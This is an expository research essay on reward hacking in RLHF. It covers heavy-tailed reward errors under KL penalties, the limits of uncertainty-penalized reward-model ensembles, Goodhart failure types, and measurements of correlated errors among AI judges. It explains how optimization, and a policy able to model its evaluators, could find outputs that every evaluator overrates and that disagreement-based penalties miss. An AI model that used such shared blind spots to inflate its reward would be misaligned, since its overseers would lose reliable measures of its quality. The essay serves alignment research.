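Take the original policy and raise the probability of scoring above some threshold t to 10/t, leaving everything else in proportion. The average reward rises by roughly 10 or more, because a fraction 10/t of the responses now scores at least t. The KL divergence is about

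(10/t) · log[(10/t) / F̄(t)]

For a heavy tail, −log F̄(t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. For the exponential tail e^(−x), −log F̄(t) equals t, and the divergence stays near 10 nats.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence with tail 1/x³ | KL divergence with tail e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
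| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and 10 with the exponential one. Replacing 10 with a larger number gives the general theorem. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models when the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the original policy. They use the facts that each step only appends a token and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

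For a light-tailed quantity, by contrast, limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean, which returns to its starting value as the divergence goes to zero. So if true quality is light-tailed and errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily high average reward while their KL divergence and gain in quality both approach zero. None of these results requires the error to be independent of quality.

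The policy in the table's last row behaves like the original on all but one response in 100,000. Its users would hardly notice a difference, even though its average reward would make it look much better. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization achieves nothing.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that when developers subtract a KL penalty of fixed strength, the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow, and quality may grow too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because once the reward is large, making a rare error more extreme increases the reward more than keeping the other responses good.

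They demonstrated the pattern by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO at a fixed KL target. They treated a reward model's score as true quality and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The total reward passed one billion while the model filled its responses with "the".

If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the optimal policy under a KL penalty favours quality exactly as it would if there were no error. This policy weights each response's original probability by e^(r/β), which equals e^(q/β) · e^(e/β), and because of independence the error factor does not affect the distribution of quality. For standard normal quality, average quality becomes 1/β, which grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The theorem requires quality to have no upper limit and the reward to have a continuous distribution. An optimal policy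 exists for every β only if the tails also fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

### Raising the bar

Tails matter for other kinds of optimization too. Kwa and colleagues analysed keeping only the outputs that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. Both their results assume that error and quality are independent and that quality has a finite mean.

| Tail of the error | Other conditions | Average quality as t rises |
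|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Quality has a much lighter tail than the error | Returns to its starting average |
| Light | Quality has no upper limit | Rises without limit |

The precise conditions are slightly stronger than the table's labels. In the heavy-tailed case, the error must be subexponential, meaning that for large x the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed x as a single error, which expresses the "one extreme term" property as an equation. The tail of quality, multiplied by t^p for some p > 1, must also become negligible compared with the tail of the error. In the light-tailed case, the error's ratio F̄(t + 1)/F̄(t) must go to zero, which rules out exponential tails.

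El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out the exponential case for quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the threshold passes 1, raising it further does not change the average quality of the responses that pass, which stays at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and 0.58 if it is 1. A response of quality 1 needs one point less of error to pass than a response of quality 0, and with an exponential tail this makes it more likely to pass by the same factor at every threshold above 1.

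Quality can first rise and then return to its average. For example, suppose quality is standard normal and the error, independent of quality, is 100 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise.

| Outputs scoring above | Average quality | Share with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 97% |

As the threshold rises from 2 to 4, good outputs become rare but the number of overrated ones stays the same, so overrated outputs come to make up most of those selected. The average quality of these overrated outputs is 0, the same as the average before any selection.

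This two-point error resembles a heavy-tailed one only over a limited range of scores. It never exceeds 100, so it is light-tailed by definition. Outputs scoring above 102 all have the error and a quality above 2, so their average quality is back at about 2.4. With a heavy-tailed error, larger errors would keep appearing and average quality would not recover.

Kwa and colleagues saw both patterns in simulated best-of-n searches with up to 65,536 samples, where quality normally varied twice as much as error. With normal errors, quality rose throughout. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose and then fell, usually after n = 100 to 1,000. With Lévy-distributed errors, whose tail is so heavy that their mean is infinite, quality never rose much above its starting average.

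Heavy tails also make the largest error in a search grow faster with the number of candidates, n. The light-tailed search bound grows with √(ln n). In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for tails of the form e^(−x^θ), the error grows on the order of (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 doubles √(ln n), but it multiplies (ln n)^(1/θ) by 16 when θ = 0.5. Power-law tails are heavier still, and this bound does not cover them.

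### An extreme error in one member or in all of them

Kwa and colleagues did not study ensembles, so applying their results to uncertainty penalties is an inference from the decomposition r_j = q + c + u_j. Suppose five members agree on a response until an error of 100 enters either one member's score or all five. The combined reward then changes as follows:

| Where the error enters | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 1 × standard deviation |
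|---|---|---|---|
| One member | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| All five members | +100 | +100 | +100 |

If the members' own errors are heavy-tailed and independent, one extreme error is far more likely than several at once, so nearly all extreme member-specific errors look like the top row. The penalty and the minimum both catch these errors, but the plain mean does not. Averaging five errors whose tails fall as 1/x³ makes a large error 25 times rarer, but the average still has a power-law tail, so enough optimization would still find large errors. The penalty should therefore clearly beat the mean when member-specific errors are heavy-tailed.

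However, a standard-deviation penalty must be strong enough to offset an outlier's effect on the mean. An outlier of size x in one of J members raises the mean by x/J and the standard deviation by x√(J − 1)/J. Subtracting κ standard deviations therefore lowers the reward only if κ exceeds 1/√(J − 1), which is 0.5 for five members and about 0.71 for three. ByteDance's recommender uses three reward models and κ = 0.01, so it would still raise the reward for a list that one model greatly overrated. A variance penalty grows with x², so it outweighs the increase in the mean when the outlier is extreme.

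An uncertainty penalty of any strength misses an extreme shared error, because the error cancels out of the disagreement between ensemble members. This cancellation doesn't depend on the shape of the tail, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* derives it before making any assumption about tails. The tail determines the size of the loss. If c is heavy-tailed and disagreement does not grow with it, the penalized reward is heavy-tailed too, and the theorem about vanishing KL divergence applies to it directly. Coste and colleagues ended overoptimization by combining an uncertainty penalty with a light KL penalty. In the heavy-tailed case, that KL penalty could fail as well, because it would be close to zero even for a policy that exploits the shared error.

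If disagreement grows in proportion to c even on the most extreme responses, a large enough κ could still remove the heavy tail.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They could not observe the error, so they examined the reward. A light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would make the reward heavy-tailed too unless quality happened to cancel it. For an ensemble member, a light-tailed reward would suggest that both c and u_j are light-tailed.

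They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. Pythia's rewards looked approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier and a tail heavier than a normal distribution's. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama 2 chat model, which are closer to what a reward model would score in practice, Starling's rewards looked light-tailed.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored only a few points above the average text, and the Llama model would almost never have written it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Keeping only the top-scoring text in about 600,000 would give the same divergence. The sequence is therefore unlike the exploits in the theorem,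 which gain a lot of reward with little divergence, though a stronger search might have found better ones.

These 2024 tests covered two models that are small by current standards. Later evidence is limited but mostly agrees with them. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on problems from a mathematics competition. In nine examples chosen to check two earlier ones, it found that the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve, although the rest did not. But responses in the top 20% are far more common than the one-in-a-million responses that heavy optimization might reach.

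Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a small policy to exploit weaknesses in an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than that of a normal distribution. This doesn't establish that the tail was heavy, because a tail can be heavier than normal and still be light. The result also describes the policy after training, whereas the theorem concerns the original policy. It does show that a test on ordinary responses may miss extreme scores that an optimizer can reach.

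Tail measurements are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for language-model outputs. The index is positive for a power law. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to change the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the change was 0.009. The raw scores, which ran from 0 to 1, gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, a sign of very heavy tails. After a transformation that removed those limits, the estimates were close to zero or slightly negative. Zhou considers the conclusion of Kwa and colleagues consistent with these results, and notes that their rewards had no upper limit to distort the estimate.

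Even a reliable estimate of zero for the index would not rule out heavy tails, because lognormal tails have an index of zero and are still heavy enough for the theorem about vanishing KL divergence to apply.

### Capping the reward

Capping a reward rules out a heavy upper tail, because a reward with such a tail has no upper limit. By this standard no actual reward model is heavy-tailed, because it accepts only finitely many inputs and so its score has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

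Reward caps do seem to help in practice. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) varied the cap during PPO training and found that a lower cap substantially reduced reward hacking, much as a stronger KL penalty did.

In the two-point example, capping scores at 2 makes every output of quality 2 or more tie with the overrated ones. A policy that chose among the tied outputs at their original rates would have an average quality of 2.3. With a cap of 4, the average would be 0.13. A cap ends the search for higher scores at a chosen threshold, but it doesn't separate the overrated outputs from the good ones tied with them. Choosing a good cap requires knowing roughly where errors begin to outnumber good responses, which can't be inferred from the members' agreement when they share the error.

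How easily a policy can reach the cap also matters. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index κ (unrelated to the penalty weight) for each prompt, even though its rewards lie between 0 and 1. It bases the estimate on how the best scores cluster near 1. The probability of scoring within u of the cap is roughly u^(1/κ). For u = 0.01, this is 10% if κ = 2 but only one in 100 million if κ = 0.25. Overrated responses near the cap could therefore be common when κ = 2 but practically out of reach when κ = 0.25.

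Capping rewards can also create errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits really are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, the agent would have no reason to prefer an enormous gain to a large one.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose replacing KL divergence in the penalty with Rényi divergence, which weights large increases in probability much more heavily. For the heavy-tailed policy in the last row of the KL table, the KL divergence is 0.0003, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18. They prove that for tails of the form e^(−x^θ), a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward. When they made a reward artificially heavy-tailed, training with a KL penalty raised the score from a separate evaluator and then sharply lowered it, while training with a Rényi penalty raised it to a stable level. The evaluator was another reward model,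 so it could share errors with the one in training. Like a cap, the Rényi penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a shared error but does not identify the error.

### When error depends on quality

The reassuring results for light tails assume that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues doubt this assumption because Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, which independent light-tailed errors should prevent. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the responses a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. They also allow that better searches might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails.

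Light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality are still not enough. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which quality is standard normal and the reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses, but makes normal errors on those with a quality between −1 and 1. Almost all very high scores then belong to mediocre responses. (The paper gives the limiting average quality as 0. It is actually 1, because responses at the top of the mediocre range need the least error, but it still fails to grow.)

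Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. For quality and error that are jointly normal, average quality among outputs scoring above t grows in proportion to t, with slope

(Var(q) + Cov(q, e)) / Var(q + e)

They show that quality rises without limit if it varies more than the error does, whatever the correlation between them. If the error varies more, quality can fall as the score rises, even when the tails are light. For example, if quality has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their correlation is −0.8, the slope of quality on score is −1/3, so each extra point of score lowers expected quality by a third of a point.

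In their heavy-tailed example, quality follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and low-quality outputs tend to have larger errors. As the threshold rises, average quality falls to 0. This is worse than the independent case, where quality only returns to its average. The fall is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail is not always more harmful. The example is artificial, but it shows that the connection between error and quality can matter as much as the tail.

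El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a more extreme case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest for the worst outputs. Optimization then selects those outputs, and average quality falls without limit. An ensemble might behave similarly if its members all scored ordinary text sensibly but sometimes gave nonsense an enormous reward.

Recent measurements do show scores behaving differently for good and bad responses. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, applied six reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers per problem from each model that wrote answers. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, with means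 μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this happens at n ≈ 260. Beyond that, more search favours wrong answers even though every tail is light. Heavy tails, by contrast, are harmless in best-of-n if the heaviest one belongs to the correct answers.

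If the wider spread for wrong answers came from member-specific errors, the members would disagree about the highest-scoring wrong answers, and an uncertainty penalty could delay the crossover. If the wider spread came from a shared error, the penalty would not move the crossover. Yano and colleagues analysed each reward model separately, so their results do not show how much of the extra spread the models share.

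## Which types of Goodhart failure the penalty reaches

Heavy tails are one reason a score can stop tracking quality under optimization, and Goodhart's law covers the wider family of such failures. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone relies on them for control. The popular adage about measures that become targets came later, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits that wording to Strathern.

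Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined more carefully. In the 2018 paper, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Here the goal is true quality q and the proxy is the ensemble's score.

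- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in it. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties is probably worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3.
- **Extremal:** very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the ordinary relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk.
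- **Causal:** the score and quality are correlated, but raising the score by some other route leaves quality unchanged. Practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller.
- **Adversarial:** another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. Aspiring professionals may lie about their height.

An ensemble can suffer each type through member-specific errors or through a shared one.

| Type | Members fail differently | Members fail alike |
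|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Averaging shrinks the noise; the penalty adds protection only if noisier responses cause more disagreement | The noise keeps its full size and the penalty deducts nothing for it |
| Extremal | Scores spread apart outside the usual range, so the penalty grows there | All members extend the same wrong trend, so the penalty stays too small |
| Causal | The penalty can make it unprofitable to raise a correlate that only some members reward | Raising the correlate earns the full reward |
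| Adversarial | The other members' scores expose an attack on one member | An attack on the common fault goes through |

The minimum rule follows the same pattern. It works when at least one member avoids the overestimate, whatever mechanism misled the others.

### Regressional: noise in the score

A reward model trained on a limited set of labels picks up accidents of those labels, and a search for high scores favours responses that the accidents happen to flatter. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model is a proxy equal to the goal plus normal noise. For an ensemble's mean score r̄, the noise is c + ū. If quality and both kinds of error are normal, independent and average zero, then

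expected quality = r̄ · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(c) + Var(u)/J)

The table uses the variances from the best-of-n example: Var(q) = 1, Var(c) = 0.4 and Var(u) = 0.6.

| Members | Expected quality per unit of score | Same figure if the shared error counted as quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Averaging alone produces the rise from 0.50 to 0.71. In this model, a variance penalty only adds noise. With five members and λ = 0.5, it lowers the slope of the best-fitting line from 0.66 to about 0.65.

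The penalty becomes useful when some responses are harder to score than others. Suppose five members give two responses the same mean score of 3, but Var(u) is 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second. Expected quality is then 2.0 for the first and 1.25 for the second, so it is correct to mark down the second, where the members disagree more. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, recommends "just use Bayes!" for regressional failure, which it calls the easiest type to beat.

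But the Bayesian correction requires Var(c), which cannot be estimated from the scores alone. If the five members' mean score is 3, a developer who assumed that they shared no error would expect a quality of 2.8, but the correct expectation is 2.0. Garrabrant suggests optimizing with one proxy and estimating the result with another whose error is independent. A sixth member of the same ensemble would not expose the developer's mistake, because its expected score for that response is also 2.8.

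Purely regressional failure leaves the ranking intact. Garrabrant notes that the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice, even though the proxy overestimates its value. A better way to combine the scores can therefore reduce waste, but the penalty isn't obviously the best way to combine them. In the school mathematics audit in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, every alternative to the plain mean overstated the selected answers more than the mean did, except weighting the members by their error covariances.

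### Extremal: outside the usual range

Garrabrant illustrates extremal failure with a score and a quality that are correlated normal variables, restricted to points within a circle of radius 5. A response that scores 4 can have a quality of up to 3, but the limit falls to about 1 at a score of 4.9 and to 0 at a score of 5. Moderate selection on the score therefore finds better responses, but extreme selection ends at a mediocre one. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply and without warning.

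Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In "model insufficiency", the learned relationship is only approximately right, and the approximation gets worse as selection moves away from the data. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself is different at the extremes.

Garrabrant counts many cases of overfitting as extremal failures, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's machine learning example is underfitting, as when a simple curve misses terms that are small in the observed range. The penalty grows when ensemble members trained on different samples overfit in different ways, because their scores spread apart, but it stays small if they all miss the same terms by being too simple in the same way.

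Experiments have found both errors on which reward models disagree and errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, found that best-of-n promoted outputs on which reward models were more likely to disagree, and an uncertainty penalty needs that disagreement to work. But in the same group's work on ensembles, every member rewarded longer and longer summaries.

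A change in regime can hide the failure completely. Manheim and Garrabrant describe wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds their design limits. Five gauges of the same make would reach that limit together and give the same wrong reading. Gauges with different limits would give different readings once the wind passed the lowest limit, but their readings would match again if every gauge stopped at the same value.

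### Causal: correlates of quality

Suppose quality is the number of facts in an answer, and the original policy always uses 20 words per fact. A reward model that gives one point per 20 words then scores every answer in its training data correctly. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to pad its answers. An answer with five facts and 100 words of filler scores 10, although its quality is 5.

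If all five members learned to count words, they all overrate the padded answer by 5. Their disagreement is zero, so the padded answer keeps its full reward. If only one member counts words and the others count facts, the scores are 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Their mean of 6 still favors padding, since the unpadded answer scores 5. Subtracting half the variance lowers the padded answer's reward to 4, which removes the incentive to pad.

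When facts and length always go together in the training data, an ensemble member can learn to reward either one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) demonstrated the problem on three benchmark tasks. Even with large amounts of preference data, the learned rewards were highly accurate on test data but produced poor policies when optimized. The paper stresses broader data coverage and actively chosen questions, which can separate causes from correlates. An ensemble helps only if its members happen to learn different correlates. If word count is the easiest pattern to learn, they may all learn it.

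Under Garrabrant's test, a failure is causal if it goes away when one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise that value. In the example, best-of-n would choose long answers from the original policy, and those do contain more facts. By this definition best-of-n cannot lead to causal failure, but reinforcement learning can, because it changes how the policy produces long answers.

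### Adversarial: another agent's goal

Officials in colonial Hanoi wanted fewer rats, so they paid a bounty for rat tails. As *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* retells the story, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed so that they could keep collecting the bounty. Five inspectors counting the tails would have agreed on the number, so a penalty based on their disagreement would not have caught the problem.

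Similarly, a contractor who labels data for reward models might secretly favour one brand. If only one member trains on the contractor's labels, the other four will score answers praising that brand lower than it does, and the disagreement will trigger the penalty. If all five train on those labels, they will all overrate the brand, and the penalty will not catch the error.

An adversary can exploit errors in the scores without corrupting the scores itself. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the score is the developers' goal plus an error X, and the adversary selects cases by the product of X and its own goal, so that its goal is well served where the score is too high. When the developers later select for high scores, they unknowingly select for the adversary's goal as well. Disagreement between ensemble members can warn of this if X is one member's error, but the penalty doesn't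 prevent it if all members share X.

Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret from adversaries, though he doubts this would work against superintelligent ones. Secrecy protects an ensemble mainly against attacks on member-specific errors, because an adversary without access to the ensemble can still look for shared errors in any similar reward model.

### Does the penalty handle noise and fail against adversaries?

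The claim that uncertainty penalties handle regressional failure but fail against adversarial failure is partly right. Random noise often differs between ensemble members, while an adversary who knows the penalized score will look for responses that the members agree on. A policy that can anticipate its evaluators could do the same.

The part of the claim about noise fits Coste and colleagues' best-of-n results with randomly flipped labels. But members trained on the same labels can also share noise by picking up the same accidental patterns, which the penalty misses even if no one exploits them.

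Shared mistakes can arise without an adversary. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) treated agreement among four language models from different families as a sign that their answer was correct. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, all four models agreed on a wrong answer for 6 of 198 problems. The paper excluded two doubtful cases and traced each of the remaining four errors to a shared convention or heuristic, such as a common modelling assumption in a chemistry problem. The panel was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems. These rates do not predict how often a reward model ensemble would fail under optimization, because the models were answering questions and nothing was optimizing against them.

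*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) is a counterexample to the adversarial half because it used disagreement among reward models to find adversarial failures. It trained a policy to attack one reward model with responses that this model scored highly and on which a set of reward models disagreed, then collected the successful attacks as adversarial examples. Because the method targets failures that ensemble members don't share, it cannot show how many shared failures remain. The paper also warns that searching for disagreement alone may return responses that every model rates highly, but to different degrees.

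The variances from the regressional example show when the penalty can detect an attack. Suppose an attacker searches for a response that one particular member overrates by 5 points. On average, 2 of those points are shared and 3 belong to that member. Expected disagreement rises from its usual 0.48 to about 1.9, so the penalty rises too. If the attacker instead finds a response that the mean of all five members overrates by 5 points, about 3.8 of those points are shared on average and expected disagreement stays at 0.48. Averaging offers protection because such responses are far rarer, but the penalty adds no further protection.

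The calculation doesn't depend on the searcher's motives. A best-of-n search over the mean and a hostile agent with access to the mean would find the same kind of response. An adversary may search harder and choose more cleverly, which makes shared errors more likely to determine the outcome, but the penalty's weakness comes from what the search targets.

### Objections to the taxonomy

Regressional failure fits Goodhart's own statement poorly. In the normal example with five members, each extra point of score predicts 0.66 points of quality at every level, so the regularity doesn't collapse under selection, and the score is an imperfect measure both before and after. But Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental type, because any inexact proxy produces it. They also concede that their categories don't match the original discussions, since Goodhart's law and related ideas were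 never laid out formally. Garrabrant regards the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind the original law.

The types are also defined in different ways. Regressional and extremal failure concern how errors are distributed, causal failure concerns how the proxy was raised, and adversarial failure concerns who raised it and why. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the types often occur together, and they acknowledge that an agent with its own goal has to work through noise, unusual conditions or causal intervention. An adversarial failure therefore usually belongs to another type as well.

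A long answer can be hard to classify because it can fit several types of Goodhart failure at once. If an ensemble member's preference for length is partly accidental, the resulting failure is regressional. If longer answers were better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length, the failure is extremal. If the policy pads its answers, the failure is causal, and if a contractor planted the preference, it is adversarial. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim reserves "causal" for cases where the action changes the causal structure. A mistaken belief about causes isn't enough to make a failure causal, and can produce a regressional or extremal failure instead.

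These labels would still matter if they led to different remedies. Manheim argues that regressional and extremal failure can be addressed with similar precautions, such as limiting optimization and checking results externally before moving far from familiar conditions. He considers causal failure harder to avoid, because causes are difficult to work out and the mistakes may appear only in deployment.

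Measurements don't separate the types cleanly either. Gao and colleagues proposed an initial mapping between the terms of their overoptimization curves and the taxonomy. Most naturally, the linear term matches regressional failure, which slows the gain in quality, and the bending term matches extremal failure, which can reverse it. When a commenter doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly, Gao replied that some regressional failure could be isolated under specific assumptions about the noise, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry". Even if the types could be separated cleanly, the shared part of each term would still be unknown, because a curve for one reward model doesn't show which of its errors another would repeat.

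## Whether errors overlap more as models become more capable

An uncertainty penalty that works with today's models could stop working with better ones for any of three reasons. First, different evaluators may make more similar errors, which would move error from the member-specific term u_j into the shared term c. Second, a stronger policy may search more outputs and find shared errors that a weaker one never reached. Third, a policy that can model how its evaluators score outputs may use this to produce outputs they all overrate. Researchers have studied error overlap in hundreds of models, but experiments on policy strength are smaller and have conflicting results, and the third concern is based mostly on argument.

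### Agreement on wrong answers

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using the published answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree 33% of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

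More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. In a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies did so about 60% of the time, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate did so about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, while sharing a company added 7 and sharing an architecture added 8.

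Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to what a reward model does. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. If the human rating is correct, the difference is c + u_j, and the correlation between two models' differences estimates ρ, the shared fraction of their error variance. The regression estimate was about 0.65 for an average pair from different companies. At that level, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because any mistake in the human rating enters every model's difference and makes the models' errors look more similar.

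Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers compared observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

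Suppose two models each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly and always assign all their probability to one answer. If they were independent, they would agree on 64.4% of the questions. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.30. On yes-or-no questions, the similarity of two such equally accurate models is exactly the correlation between their errors, so it serves as ρ. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

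The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by performance and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on two broad collections of questions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Preliminary evidence suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to restore diversity.

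Mistakes in the answer keys could account for part of the trend in both studies. Strong models would agree on the correct answers to the affected questions, and the researchers would count this as agreement on errors. If 2% of the answers in the key were wrong, they could account for up to 2 of the 40 percentage points of error in a model with 60% accuracy, but up to 2 of the 5 points in a model with 95% accuracy. Both studies also compare different models at one time and do not follow one developer's models as they improve.

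Both studies mainly tested models that answer questions, so applying their results to reward models is an extrapolation. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models still differed between pretraining runs at the largest size, but that was only 3 billion parameters, and every run used the same recipe.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much language models' errors overlap when they act as judges. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of 1,000 pairs. A third of the pairs came from those that people disagreed on most.

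The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes by the formula for the effective number of members. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In more than half of the mistakes on those 51 pairs, a judge labeled the pair a contradiction when people did not, so the judges tended to err in the same direction.

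Disagreement among the judges still indicated a higher chance of error. The majority answer was right 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented, compared with 90.9% when all nine agreed. The published counts also imply that, of the 51 pairs all nine judges got wrong, they split between the two wrong answers on 22 and gave the same wrong answer on 29. An uncertainty penalty could respond to the 22 splits but not to the 29 unanimous errors.

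Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes. Having fewer judges explains part of that drop, but the average correlation must also have risen to about 0.44. Kohli's explanation is that the best judges fail on the same hard items, which fits the trend in the larger studies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

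### Why pairwise correlation understates joint failure

An average correlation describes pairs of judges, but a penalty fails when every member makes the same error. Suppose three judges each assess 1,000 items, in two different panels:

| Items on which | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge is wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Each pair of judges is wrong together | 80 | 80 |
| All three judges are wrong | 0 | 80 |

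The correlation between any two judges is 0.25 in both panels. When two judges are wrong, the third is always right and disagrees with them in the first panel, but is always wrong too in the second. The pairwise figures therefore can't distinguish the panels. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the general result that pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models fail together, which is a classical fact of probability.

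Real pools of models could resemble the second panel because some questions defeat everyone. Chen models this with a fraction π of questions on which every model fails, while on the rest each model fails independently with probability α₀. The chance that all m models fail is then

π + (1 − π)α₀^m

With π = 0.03 and α₀ = 0.15, all five members of an ensemble fail on 3.0% of questions, and adding members cannot bring that below 3%. Five independent models with the same individual error rate would all fail on about 0.02%. The correlation between two models' errors is only 0.15, so the pool looks diverse despite these shared failures.

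In Chen's test of 15 language models on a mix of standard benchmarks, all 15 failed on the same 3.3% of the questions, while a common statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted 0.11%. Chen warns that this thirtyfold gap is greatly overstated. The statistical model gives each language model a hidden, normally distributed variable and counts a failure when the variable crosses a threshold. The fit used the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes, but it should have used the correlation between the hidden variables, which is higher.

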